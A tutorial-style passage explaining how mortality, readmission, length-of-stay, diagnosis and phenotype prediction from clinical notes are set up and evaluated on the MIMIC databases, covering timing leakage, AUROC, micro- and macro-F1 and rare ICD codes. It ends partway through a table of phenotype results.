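# Predicting Mortality, Diagnoses and Phenotypes from Clinical Notes: Models and How to Evaluate Them

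## Clinical notes, outcome labels and black-box models

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors, nurses and other staff write about a patient during care. Hospitals hold them in very large numbers, and researchers train neural networks on them (programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers) to estimate what will happen to a patient or to establish what illness a patient has. Three tasks account for most of this work, according to van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*:

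- Mortality prediction estimates the probability that a patient will die within a stated period, most often before leaving the hospital.
- Diagnosis prediction estimates which diagnoses the record will list when the patient leaves.
- Phenotyping decides from the record whether a patient meets stated criteria for a condition.

### The notes of one hospital stay

Mrs Doyle, an invented patient, is 74 and has diabetes and heart failure. She comes to the emergency department on a Monday evening, feverish and short of breath. The emergency doctor examines her, orders blood tests and a chest X-ray, and writes an emergency report. A radiologist then writes a radiology report with set headings for the reason for the X-ray, any earlier images for comparison, the findings, and an overall impression, which in her case is pneumonia.

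The hospital admits her that night. The admitting doctor takes her history, examines her and writes an admission note, which US hospitals also call the "history and physical". Under the federal rule on medical records, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), the hospital must put the note in her record within 24 hours after admission. The note is partly administrative. At Banner Health, a US hospital group, it must justify the admission as well as set out the treatment plan.

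Every day, nurses summarise their shifts in nursing notes, and doctors write progress notes on her condition and response to treatment. On Wednesday night her blood pressure falls, the team moves her to the intensive care unit (ICU), and an infection specialist adds a consultation report. The staff write these notes without knowing how the stay will end, so Wednesday's progress note might list three possible causes for the fall in blood pressure, two of them wrong.

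She recovers and goes home on the tenth day. The responsible doctor then dictates a discharge summary of the entire stay, as described in PhysioNet's *Notes*, a guide to an early hospital database. Doctors at Banner Health have up to seven days after discharge to finish it. The summary gives the next doctor a coherent story, but *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from such summaries, warns that they select information in retrospect, may contain text copied from earlier encounters, and may omit the competing hypotheses and uncertainty of the time. Mrs Doyle's summary would probably give septic shock from pneumonia as the cause and leave out the two wrong guesses.

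For prediction, when a note was written matters as much as its content. A model meant to alert ward staff on Tuesday morning can use the admission note and the X-ray report if staff have filed them by then, but not the discharge summary, which hasn't been written yet.

### Structured data and ICD codes

Besides notes, the hospital stores structured data, the parts of the record kept as fields and numbers, such as vital signs, laboratory results, orders and codes. The order for Mrs Doyle's X-ray is structured data with a timestamp, while the radiologist's reading of the X-ray is text.

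The most important codes here are those of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), because researchers often use them as the outcome to predict. Each ICD code stands for a diagnosis. For example, 038.9 means "unspecified septicemia" in the ninth revision. US hospitals switched to the more detailed tenth revision in October 2015.

People derive these codes from the text. At the Boston hospital whose records most researchers use, trained staff read the signed notes and decide which diagnoses to bill, according to the page on MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table. Coders may also have to ask the doctor about an unclear point, and Banner Health gives doctors seven days to reply. Staff can revise codes during a stay, and the codes become final only after discharge, as Ramadan, Liu and colleagues stress in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, a study of models that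 take codes as inputs. The federal rule gives hospitals 30 days after discharge to enter the final diagnosis and complete the record. The Boston data include only the final codes, with no log of changes, so a researcher cannot tell which of them existed at a given point in the stay.

The codes also follow billing conventions. In the Boston data, according to the same documentation, coders must list the infectious agent as a sepsis patient's first billed condition and sepsis as the second, regardless of which concerned the doctors more. A network that learns to predict codes therefore learns what coders recorded, which overlaps heavily with what the patient had but can differ from it.

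### The MIMIC databases

Clinical notes contain names, dates and private facts, so few hospitals let outsiders see them. The main exception is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get access after they take a course in research ethics and sign a data use agreement. The curators remove identifying details from the text and shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals between events.

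Two versions of the MIMIC database are in wide use. The older one, MIMIC-III, covers intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012, and 11.5% of its adult admissions ended in death in the hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Its successor, MIMIC-IV, adds patients from the emergency department and first covered 2008 to 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). In July 2024 the curators added data from 2020 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*).

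| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Intensive care | Intensive care and emergency department |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 (2008–2019 before version 3.0) |
| Hospital admissions | 49,785 (adults) | 546,028 (version 3.0) |
| Clinical notes | About 2.1 million: nursing and physician notes, heart-test and imaging reports, discharge summaries | 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports |
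| ICD revision | Ninth | Ninth and tenth |

The row on clinical notes matters most for prediction from text. MIMIC-IV has many more patients than MIMIC-III but far fewer kinds of note. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports as free text, and the MIMIC website lists the same two types. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) lists the missing types as admission, nursing, physician and progress notes.

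This rules out the most natural experiment, giving a model Mrs Doyle's admission note on Tuesday morning and asking for an estimate. Researchers can try to approximate it on MIMIC-III with the nursing and physician notes from the first day, but on MIMIC-IV they have to choose between two substitutes.

One option is to use radiology reports alone, but many patients have none when the estimate is due. To predict death using data from the first six hours in intensive care, Ismukhamedova and colleagues found a usable report for 12,830 of 65,366 patients (19.6%). *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model that makes a new prediction every hour. In that study, 33.6% of ICU stays had no radiology report, and the model received a row of zeros in place of text. The text-only version performed close to chance, which the paper attributes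 partly to the scarcity of reports.

The other substitute is to cut the discharge summary down to the parts that describe the patient on arrival. *DeVisE* (2025), a set of tests for medical language models, uses "admission notes" made this way, which keep the complaint, present illness, earlier illnesses, medicines on admission, allergies, physical examination, and family and social history. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports keeping only the complaint, medicines on admission and past history, but acknowledges that its design does not establish performance at a fixed early time after admission. The same limitation applies to other studies that use this method, because a doctor finished the source document at the end of the stay, and a doctor who knows the final diagnosis may choose different facts for the opening history.

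Timestamps do not fully solve the problem. MIMIC-IV gives each discharge summary a charted time and a stored time. According to MIMIC's page on the *discharge* table, the charted time is not necessarily when the doctor finished writing. The stored time is usually when the doctor completed and signed the note. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found 1,211 ICU stays with a summary charted in the first six hours. A filter based on charted time would have let these summaries through, but in 98.6% of those stays the summary entered the system only after the six hours were over, and the patients died at a rate of 34.85%, against 12.02% across all stays. The presence of such a summary would therefore have given a model considerable information about who died.

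MIMIC-III has a cruder version of this problem. According to the MIMIC documentation, its discharge summaries and heart-test reports have a date but no time of day, and its radiology reports don't record when they were saved. In the newest MIMIC-IV release, the 2020–2022 stays may have no notes, because the public notes were released in January 2023, eighteen months before those stays were added to the structured tables.

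### Training sets and test sets

Most models in this field learn by supervised training on past cases, each with an input and a label. For a mortality model, the input might be the text of Mrs Doyle's admission note, and the label would be 0 because she survived, or 1 if she had died. The network turns the text into numbers and combines them with its internal numbers, called weights, to produce a probability. At first the probabilities are useless. After each batch of cases, the training procedure compares them with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over thousands of cases, usually going through them several times.

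A network with enough weights can memorise its training cases, so its success on them is little evidence that it will predict well for new patients. Researchers therefore divide the patients into three sets before training. They use the training set to adjust the weights and a smaller validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to calculate the score that the paper reports. Ismukhamedova and colleagues, for example, assigned 45,756 patients to training, 9,804 to validation and 9,806 to the test.

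They divided the data by patient, which matters because many people enter the hospital more than once and their notes repeat the same history. If one of a patient's admissions were in the training set and another in the test set, the network could do well on the second by recognising the patient. Ramadan and colleagues divided their data by admission date, with later admissions for testing, and removed from the test set anyone who also appeared in training. Training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV carries the same risk on a larger scale, because the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012. The curators issued new patient identifiers, so nobody can match the patients directly. They therefore published a subset of MIMIC-III with only those patients who are absent from MIMIC-IV.

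### Black boxes

Suppose the finished model gives Mrs Doyle a 0.31 probability of dying in the hospital. Her doctor will want to know why. A traditional severity score such as SAPS-II adds up points for a small set of measurements and patient characteristics, so the doctor can see which items raised the total and discount any that rest on a faulty blood sample. The doctor can't check the network's prediction this way, because it is the result of millions of multiplications, none of which corresponds by itself to a medical reason.

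Here, a "black box" is a model that gives a probability without reasons a clinician can check. A neural network can be a black box even if all its weights are published, because a doctor who reads them still cannot tell whether the estimate came from the patient's pneumonia, the patient's age or the wording of the note.

### AUROC, worked by hand

Because researchers can't see why a black-box model makes a prediction, they judge it mainly by its results on the test set. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

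| Patient | Predicted probability of death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Died |
| B | 0.50 | Survived |
| C | 0.35 | Died |
| D | 0.20 | Survived |
| E | 0.10 | Survived |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the patient who died has the higher score. If patients A and C died and B, D and E survived, there are six pairs. A has a higher score than all three survivors, while C has a higher score than D and E but a lower one than B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

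The name comes from a graph that gives the same number. Suppose an alarm sounds when a patient's score is above a threshold. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the graph plots the share of deaths that set off the alarm (vertical axis) against the share of survivors that do (horizontal axis). In the example, the curve has height 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6.

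The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five probabilities leaves it at 0.83, even though patient A's predicted risk drops from 0.80 to 0.40. Calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates, must be measured separately.

### What a high score could mean

An AUROC of 0.90 on unseen Boston patients would show that the model ranks those patients well from the text it received, but not how it does so. Van Aken and colleagues compared three networks with similar AUROCs for mortality, between 0.826 and 0.843. When they changed only the patient's age in the notes, one network's estimates barely changed for any age up to 89, while another's followed the death rates by age in the training data.

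A model could achieve a high score by using descriptions of the patient's condition, such as failing kidneys, low oxygen or a spreading infection. It could also use a sentence written after the patient had begun to die, a remark that the family is on its way, which reflects a doctor's own expectation of death, or a form that one unit fills in only for its sickest patients. Any of these can raise the AUROC on a test set from the same hospital, but they are not equally useful on the ward. The late sentence will not be there when the doctor needs the estimate, a prediction based on the remark repeats an opinion doctors already hold, and the form may not exist in the next hospital. The AUROC alone cannot separate these cases, so evaluating any such model requires finding out which of them produced its score.

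## Setting up mortality, readmission and length-of-stay prediction

"Predicting death" can describe very different tasks. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, examined 28 studies that predicted mortality from MIMIC data. The outcomes ranged from death in the hospital to death within two years of discharge, and the models used anywhere from five hours of data to the entire stay. The published AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.96, and readers can't tell how much of that spread comes from better models without comparing the tasks.

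To define a task, researchers must decide which patients to include, when the model makes its prediction, how long after that a death counts, which notes the model may use, and how to find out about deaths outside the hospital. Each decision changes how hard the task is and how a hospital could use the prediction.

### Prediction time and horizon

The prediction time is when the model must give its estimate, using only the information available by then. The horizon is the period after the prediction time in which the outcome counts. If the prediction time is Monday night, a model for Mrs Doyle can use her emergency report, X-ray report and admission note. If it is Friday night, the model can also use the fall in her blood pressure, her move to intensive care and the infection specialist's opinion. The Friday estimate would probably be more accurate, but it would come too late to affect her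 first four days of care.

Because researchers work with past records, they can also set the prediction time by counting back from the end of each stay. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) tested how this affects the score in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*. Using 49,909 adult admissions from MIMIC-III, they trained a simple classifier on structured data from the 12 hours before the prediction time. In one version, the prediction time was 12 hours after admission. In the other, it was 24 hours before death or discharge. When the prediction time was counted back from the end of the stay in both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.963. The same kind of model did significantly worse on test patients 12 hours after admission.

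Counting back from death or discharge makes the task easy because patients about to go home are nearly well and patients about to die are usually very ill. It also makes the score useless for predicting how the model will perform in practice, since nobody on a ward knows that a patient is 24 hours from death or discharge. Two of the studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed did this, using five hours of data starting 17 hours before death or ICU discharge, and reported AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.934.

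The remedy is to set prediction times by counting forward from an event that does not depend on the outcome, such as admission. The model can then give one estimate per stay or a new one at regular intervals, and it should be trained on examples that follow the same schedule. When Sherman and colleagues tested models repeatedly throughout the stay, a model trained only on data from the first 12 hours had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.882 for one trained on examples from the entire stay.

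Some researchers choose a random time in each stay instead. Johnson and Mark, in *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, reached an AUROC of 0.920 this way with structured data. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, applied the idea to text. They ordered the MIMIC-III notes from 702 admissions by time and split each sequence at a random moment before discharge. They gave the earlier notes to the prediction model and used a language model to determine from the later ones what had happened. Random times cover early and late parts of the stay, but the range they are drawn from still depends on when the stay ends, which staff cannot know in advance.

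The prediction horizon can be a fixed period, such as 30 days, or can end at discharge. In-hospital mortality counts only deaths before discharge, so it partly measures where patients die. A hospital that transfers dying patients to a hospice records fewer in-hospital deaths than one that keeps them on the ward, even if the patients are equally ill. A fixed horizon avoids this problem, but researchers then need data on deaths outside the hospital.

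### Input and exclusions

A model's score depends heavily on how much of the stay its input covers. Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the patient groups of the studies they reviewed and trained the same type of model on the same kinds of vital signs and laboratory results for each. The models predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.88 using data from the first 12 hours and 0.98 using data from the entire stay. The patient groups differed somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from measurements taken shortly before death.

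Exclusions can be just as important. Some studies in the review required more than 100 words of notes per patient, and one also required more than six notes. These rules select patients about whom staff wrote a lot. Another study included only "full code" patients (those with no limits on resuscitation), which excluded many patients whose deaths doctors expected.

Some studies don't report all of their exclusions. One study of death within a year of discharge reported a death rate of 12.06% and an AUROC of 0.853. When Johnson and colleagues reproduced it, they got a death rate of 24.63% and an AUROC of 0.912. They suspect that the original study excluded patients who died in the hospital but didn't report this, perhaps because it seemed obvious. Including these patients can raise the AUROC because a patient who has already died by the end of the input is easy to classify. The two models also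 differed, however, so the exclusion may not explain the entire gap in AUROC.

It helps to check whether staff could apply each exclusion at the prediction time. They can exclude children and patients without notes, but they cannot yet know who will later return to intensive care.

### How researchers find out who died

In-hospital death is the most reliable outcome because the hospital records the deaths that occur there, provided the label includes only actual deaths. In *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018) also counted patients as dead from the first note of "do not resuscitate" or "comfort measures only". A model trained on that label learns partly to predict decisions by doctors and families to limit treatment.

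Dates for deaths outside the hospital have to come from other records. MIMIC-III uses Social Security data. MIMIC-IV instead matches patients to the Massachusetts death registry by name, date of birth and social security number, because its curators doubted the quality of the Social Security data (Johnson et al.). It also excludes death dates more than a year after a patient's last discharge, which rules out predicting mortality over longer horizons.

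According to the same paper, a missing date means that the patient was alive for at least that year. This is too strong, because a state registry cannot trace someone who moved away and died in another state. "No recorded death" would be more accurate. Most of the errors are deaths labelled as survivals. *Short-term mortality after intensive care admission*, a study of leukaemia patients, gives a range for one-year mortality by first assuming that all discharged patients without a death date survived the year, then assuming that they all died.

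### The 2017 benchmark: death after 48 hours in intensive care

*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) provides a set of tasks and code for MIMIC-III so that different teams can test models on the same patients. The tasks use structured data, but researchers who work with notes have borrowed the selection rules.

The team started with over 60,000 ICU stays. They removed patients under 18 and all hospital admissions with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, which left 42,276 stays. For the mortality task, they also removed stays that lasted less than 48 hours, had an unknown length or had no measurements in the first 48 hours. This left 21,139 stays, and in 2,797 of them (13.23%) the patient died before hospital discharge.

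The model receives 17 variables from the first 48 hours in the ICU, so the prediction time is hour 48, and the horizon runs until the patient leaves the hospital. Earlier models typically used 12 to 24 hours of data, but the team wanted a window long enough to show whether a patient was getting better or worse. With this longer window, patients who die or recover within two days never get an estimate. Mrs Doyle, who entered the ICU on Wednesday night, would get hers on Friday night if she was still there. The estimate could help her doctors review her treatment, but it would come too late for deciding on Monday whether she needed intensive care.

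Staff could apply the 48-hour rule in practice, because at hour 48 they know who is still in the unit, but they could not limit predictions to patients with a single ICU stay, because they don't yet know who will get worse again and return. The test set therefore lacks some patients who would be included in real use and who may be at higher risk than average. The variable horizon also matters, because Harutyunyan and colleagues found that performance fell as the length of stay increased.

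The same benchmark has a task better suited to an alarm. The model predicts every hour, starting four hours after ICU admission, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. The patient does so in only 2.06% of about 3.4 million hourly examples. Even a model with an AUROC of 0.91 on this task predicted many deaths only in the last few hours and missed a few entirely.

### The 2021 task: from admission note to outcome

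A hospital would often like an estimate much earlier, when the patient arrives. van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, designed a task for this purpose. They cut MIMIC-III discharge summaries down to simulated admission notes in these steps:

1. They removed duplicates and notes about newborns.
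2. They split each summary into sections by searching for its headings.
3. With the help of doctors, they identified the sections whose content staff know at admission, from the chief complaint to the social history, the same set that *DeVisE* keeps.
4. They deleted all other sections, including the account of the hospital stay, and dropped summaries that had none of the admission sections.
5. For the mortality task, they applied a filter for phrases such as "patient deceased", which sometimes appeared even in the sections they kept.

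The resulting dataset has 48,745 notes, averaging about 400 words. Each is labeled with four outcomes: the diagnoses at discharge (1,266 groups of ICD codes), the procedures during the stay (711 groups), death in the hospital, and length of stay. Patients died in 5,136 cases, or 10.5%. The best model whose earlier training excluded the test notes was the team's own CORe, with an AUROC of 0.840 for mortality.

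Discharge summaries are written with hindsight, so admission notes simulated from them don't strictly reflect what was known at admission. The choice of patients also depends on the future. MIMIC-III covers only people who received intensive care, and staff may not know at admission who will need it. In MIMIC-IV, 2.1% of all hospital admissions ended in death, against 11.6% of ICU stays, according to Johnson and colleagues. A model trained on the simulated notes but used for all admissions would be applied to a much healthier population. Its predicted probabilities of death would probably be too high, and its ranking of patients might also change.

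### Death within 30 days of discharge

*LCD benchmark* (Yoon, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets the prediction time at discharge. The model reads the complete discharge summary (median 1,687 words) and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The team hopes these predictions will prompt timely conversations about end-of-life care.

They began with 65,330 MIMIC-IV admissions that included an ICU stay. They excluded patients who died in the hospital and those whom the structured data listed as discharged to a hospice, because staff already expected these patients to die soon. The resulting dataset has 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients, and 1,830 notes (3.7%) belong to patients who died within the 30 days. The registry gives only the date of death, so the researchers counted in whole days. Mu and Chen (2026) later trained and tested their models on this dataset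 in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*.

A readmission model can properly use the account of the hospital stay, which would reveal the answer in mortality or length-of-stay prediction. But it can't make a prediction until the doctor finishes the summary. If Mrs Doyle's doctor takes the full seven days that Banner Health allows, about a quarter of the prediction period will have passed before the estimate is available.

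Removing expected deaths makes the task harder and more useful, but excluding hospice discharges does not remove all of them. Yoon and colleagues examined the 29 deaths that three models all predicted correctly. The notes for all 29 mentioned comfort care or an order not to resuscitate or intubate. Some of these patients had gone home with hospice care or to a nursing facility, so the structured field did not list them as hospice discharges. For these patients, the models may have done little more than detect a decision that staff had already written down.

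Because few patients die within 30 days, even a model that ranks patients well can miss most deaths and flag many survivors. One of the networks had an AUROC of 0.847, but at the threshold the researchers used, it found only 22% of the deaths, and about 44% of the patients it flagged died within 30 days. Some of its errors depend on the 30-day cut-off or on the registry's death dates. All three models wrongly flagged 18 patients counted as survivors. One of them died after 61 days and another after 106. Three more had no recorded death date, but a doctor who reviewed their notes thought they were unlikely to live long.

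### Readmission and length of stay

Readmission prediction also usually starts at discharge, and the outcome is a return to the hospital within a fixed period such as 30 days. *ClinicRealm*, a comparison of language models with older methods, includes this task on MIMIC-IV notes. The outcome depends on the hospital as well as the patient. When beds are short, a doctor may treat a returning patient in the emergency department and send them home, but admit the same patient in a quieter week. Hospital policy also determines who stays for observation without a full admission. By Yoon and colleagues' counts, about 40% of the 431,231 admissions in MIMIC-IV version 2.2 have an observation type, so researchers have to state whether these stays count. They should also state how they treat planned returns, and that MIMIC does not record returns to unrelated hospitals.

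Death is a competing event for readmission because it prevents readmission from happening. A patient who dies at home five days after discharge cannot return on day 20. If researchers label this patient "not readmitted", the model learns to group some of the sickest patients with those who recovered. In the 30-day dataset, this could affect up to 3.7% of the notes. Researchers can avoid this by predicting "death or readmission" as one outcome, or by estimating the two risks separately. Excluding the patients who died would require information that staff don't have at discharge.

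Length of stay has similar problems. A patient may be well enough to leave but wait days for a nursing-home place, and van Aken and colleagues mention insurance as another non-clinical influence. They divide stays into four classes: up to 3 days, 3 to 7 days, 1 to 2 weeks, and longer. The classes total 43,609 patients, exactly the number who survived, so the researchers evidently excluded those who died, which nobody could do at admission. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead predict the remaining time in the ICU every hour until discharge or death. This keeps patients who die in the data, but someone who will die in six hours gets the same label as someone who will leave the unit in six hours.

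Both teams found length of stay harder to predict than mortality. CORe's AUROC was 0.725 for length of stay and 0.840 for mortality. In the 2017 benchmark, the best model that predicted the number of hours was off by 94 hours on average. Predicting a coarser outcome worked better. With 24 hours of data, a model could separate stays of more than a week from shorter ones with an AUROC of 0.84. That may be enough to plan beds for the following week, but not to schedule a particular patient's discharge.

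### A specification for any paper

Papers often describe their prediction task incompletely. When Johnson and colleagues tried to recreate the patient groups from 38 experiments, half of their groups were at least 25% larger or smaller than the originals. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) still lists inconsistent patient selection as an obstacle to reproducing results. An exact rule such as "at least one heart rate measurement" is much easier to reproduce than "no missing data".

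The table sets out the three mortality tasks. Readers can add a column for another paper and ask its authors about any cell they can't fill. For readmission or length of stay, the row on deaths should also state how the researchers labelled patients who died before readmission or discharge.

| | 2017 benchmark | 2021 admission task | 30-day dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which patients?** | Adults in intensive care, MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III patients other than newborns | Patients who left the hospital alive after intensive care, MIMIC-IV |
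| **Prediction time?** | 48 hours after ICU admission | Hospital admission, in name | Discharge, once the summary exists |
| **Input?** | 17 structured variables from the 48 hours | Admission sections of the discharge summary | Entire discharge summary |
| **Outcome and horizon?** | Death before hospital discharge | Death before hospital discharge | Death within 30 days after discharge |
| **Who is excluded?** | ICU stays under 48 hours; several ICU stays or transfers | Summaries without admission sections | In-hospital deaths; recorded hospice discharges |
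| **Could staff apply the selection at the prediction time?** | Not the rule on several ICU stays | No, because later intensive care determines who is in the data | Yes |
| **How do researchers know who died?** | Date of death compared with hospital dates | Hospital record | Massachusetts registry |
| **Cases and deaths?** | 21,139; 2,797 (13.2%) | 48,745; 5,136 (10.5%) | 49,832; 1,830 (3.7%) |
| **What could a hospital do with the estimate?** | Review treatment on the third day in the ICU | Identify high-risk patients on arrival | Plan follow-up and end-of-life care |

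## Setting up diagnosis prediction and phenotyping

Diagnosis prediction is harder to set up than mortality prediction, which has a single yes-or-no outcome that the hospital usually knows. A patient can leave with a dozen diagnoses out of thousands of possible ones, and someone has to decide which of them count as true. Papers also use "diagnosis prediction" and "phenotyping" for tasks that differ in what the model reads and how much it must infer.

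### Forecasting, coding and phenotyping

Mrs Doyle's heart failure shows the differences. Suppose her admission note mentions only a "history of heart failure". On the eighth day, after she has recovered from the infection, an ultrasound scan shows that her heart pumps out 25% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Doctors call this share the ejection fraction (EF), which is above 50% in a healthy heart. Her discharge summary therefore lists "chronic systolic heart failure, EF 25%", meaning that her heart has pumped weakly for a long time.

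**Forecasting** means predicting her discharge diagnoses from what staff know at admission, as in the 2021 task with simulated admission notes. On Monday night nobody has measured her ejection fraction, so the model has to infer the type of heart failure from indirect evidence such as her medicines and earlier illnesses. It also has to estimate the probability of septic shock, which won't develop until Wednesday.

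However, the text already contains some of the diagnoses the model must predict. Her admission note mentions diabetes, and the X-ray report lists pneumonia as its overall impression. A model can get much of its score by copying illnesses already recorded in the text. Papers that claim to predict future diagnoses should therefore report results separately for diagnoses that the admission note doesn't mention.

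**ICD coding** means assigning codes to the finished discharge summary. Her heart failure should be coded as I50.22 (chronic systolic), not I50.21 (acute systolic) or I50.31 (acute diastolic). Her doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the model only has to find it in the summary and match it to a code. This could save the billing department work, but a high score doesn't show that the model could have diagnosed her.

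**Phenotyping** means deciding whether a patient's record meets stated criteria. *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) defined "advanced heart disease" as any consideration of a heart transplant, a severely narrowed aortic valve, severe disease of the heart muscle, or an ejection fraction of 30% or less. A history of heart failure was not enough. Mrs Doyle qualifies because her summary gives an ejection fraction of 25%, which a model can find and compare with the cut-off. If it were 35%, she would keep the code I50.22 but might not have the phenotype.

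The right statement can still be hard to find. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) reports that 92% of MIMIC-III discharge summaries contain a list of discharge diagnoses. The lists are short, and software that searched them for the 400 most frequent codes recovered only about 10% of the codes that coders had assigned. The software missed some wordings, but many of the codes it didn't recover must rest on statements elsewhere in the record.

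### One probability per code

Forecasting and coding are usually multi-label tasks, which means several answers can be correct for the same patient. The network reads the text and computes a separate probability for each code. For Mrs Doyle it might give 0.97 for diabetes, 0.90 for pneumonia and 0.15 for septic shock. These don't have to add up to 1, because she can have all three. To get a list of predicted codes, researchers choose a threshold and keep every code with a probability above it. Some language models generate a list of codes directly, without giving probabilities.

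Researchers usually score the predicted list with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the model predicted. F1 equals 2 × correct predictions ÷ (2 × correct predictions + false alarms + misses) and ranges from 0 to 1.

With thousands of codes, there are two common ways to get a single score. Micro-F1 adds up the correct predictions, false alarms and misses for all codes and then applies the formula once. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each code and averages the results. Suppose a model tests 1,000 patients for three diseases:

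| Disease | Patients with it | Patients found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 300 | 240 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Rare disease A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare disease B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has 240 correct predictions, 60 false alarms and 70 misses, so its micro-F1 is 480/610, or 0.79. Its macro-F1 is 0.27. The micro-F1 is almost as high as the F1 for heart failure alone, even though the model never finds a patient with either rare disease.

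### The long tail of rare codes

Real code lists are far more lopsided. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 69.6% of the about 26,000 ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV appear fewer than ten times. It cites a micro-F1 of 0.570 and a macro-F1 of 0.049 on the full set of codes for PLM-ICD, a neural network that many coding papers use for comparison.

The macro score depends heavily on which codes researchers include. On about 8,000 codes that appear at least ten times, PLM-ICD had a macro-F1 of 0.211, four times as high as in the other test, while its micro-F1 hardly changed (0.585). Different teams prepared the data for the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but a macro-F1 means little without the number of codes and the rule for excluding them.

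A high AUROC can also obscure poor performance. PLM-ICD had an average AUROC of 0.919 across all 26,000 codes, but its macro-F1 was 0.049. For a code with that AUROC, a patient who has the disease ranks, on average, below about 8% of the patients who don't. If only one of 20,000 discharge summaries belongs to a patient with the disease, about 1,600 others would rank above it.

More training data helps a little. Liu and Nguyen built a model that uses the written description of each code, so it can learn from records coded in either ICD-9 or ICD-10. In a simpler version of the model, adding ICD-9 records raised the micro-F1 for rare ICD-10 codes from 0.084 to 0.107.

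Language models have the same difficulty when they learn from past coding. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models to write each code as a short sequence of labels, with related codes sharing their first labels. This helped the models learn from similar diseases, and micro-F1 on MIMIC-IV was 1.3 to 8.0 percentage points higher than when models wrote the codes themselves. Even so, the best model had a micro-F1 of 0.595 and a macro-F1 of 0.122 across 16,155 codes.

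A system that looks up codes depends less on training examples. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, tested several systems on 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, chosen to include enough rare codes. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 was 0.656 for codes with more than 1,000 training examples but 0.227 for those with 100 or fewer. CodeSeeker uses a language model to search for codes and check them against the official guidelines. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 0.607 on the common codes and 0.560 on the rare ones.

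The same system, CodeSeeker, almost completely failed on a second set of summaries, which involved injuries and their causes, with a micro-F1 between 0.010 and 0.027. If a patient breaks a hip at home, the coding rules can require one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. CodeSeeker's fixed sequence of steps did not retrieve these companion codes. A more flexible system, with nine tools for finding codes, checking them, consulting the guidelines and submitting the answer, reached 0.276 to 0.363 using the same model. Most of the codes it missed had not appeared in any of its search results.

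PLM-ICD scored 0.256 to 0.435 on these codes without looking anything up, probably because it had learned from past cases which codes coders add together. This is useful for billing, but it reflects coding practice more than medicine. Yock and colleagues used fixed model versions, and newer versions may do better.

### Ten phenotypes labelled by clinicians

Phenotyping studies can avoid billing codes by having clinicians read and label the notes. Gehrmann and colleagues did this for 1,610 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, about half of them from patients with at least three ICU visits within a year. Each note received at least two labels per phenotype from a group of seven clinicians and clinical researchers, and a senior clinician settled uncertain cases.

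The team then compared two ways of finding the phenotypes. In concept extraction, a program called cTAKES finds medical terms in the text and recognises when they are negated. A simple classifier then predicts the phenotypes from these terms. The other method, a convolutional neural network, learns from the labelled notes which short phrases matter. The team trained the models on 70% of the notes and tested them on 20%, or about 320.

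For concept extraction, the table gives the better of two results, one using all terms and one using only the terms that clinicians considered relevant. Kappa measures agreement between the people who labelled the notes. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Phenotype | Notes with it | Kappa | F1, neural network | F1, concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
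| Advanced cancer | 161 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
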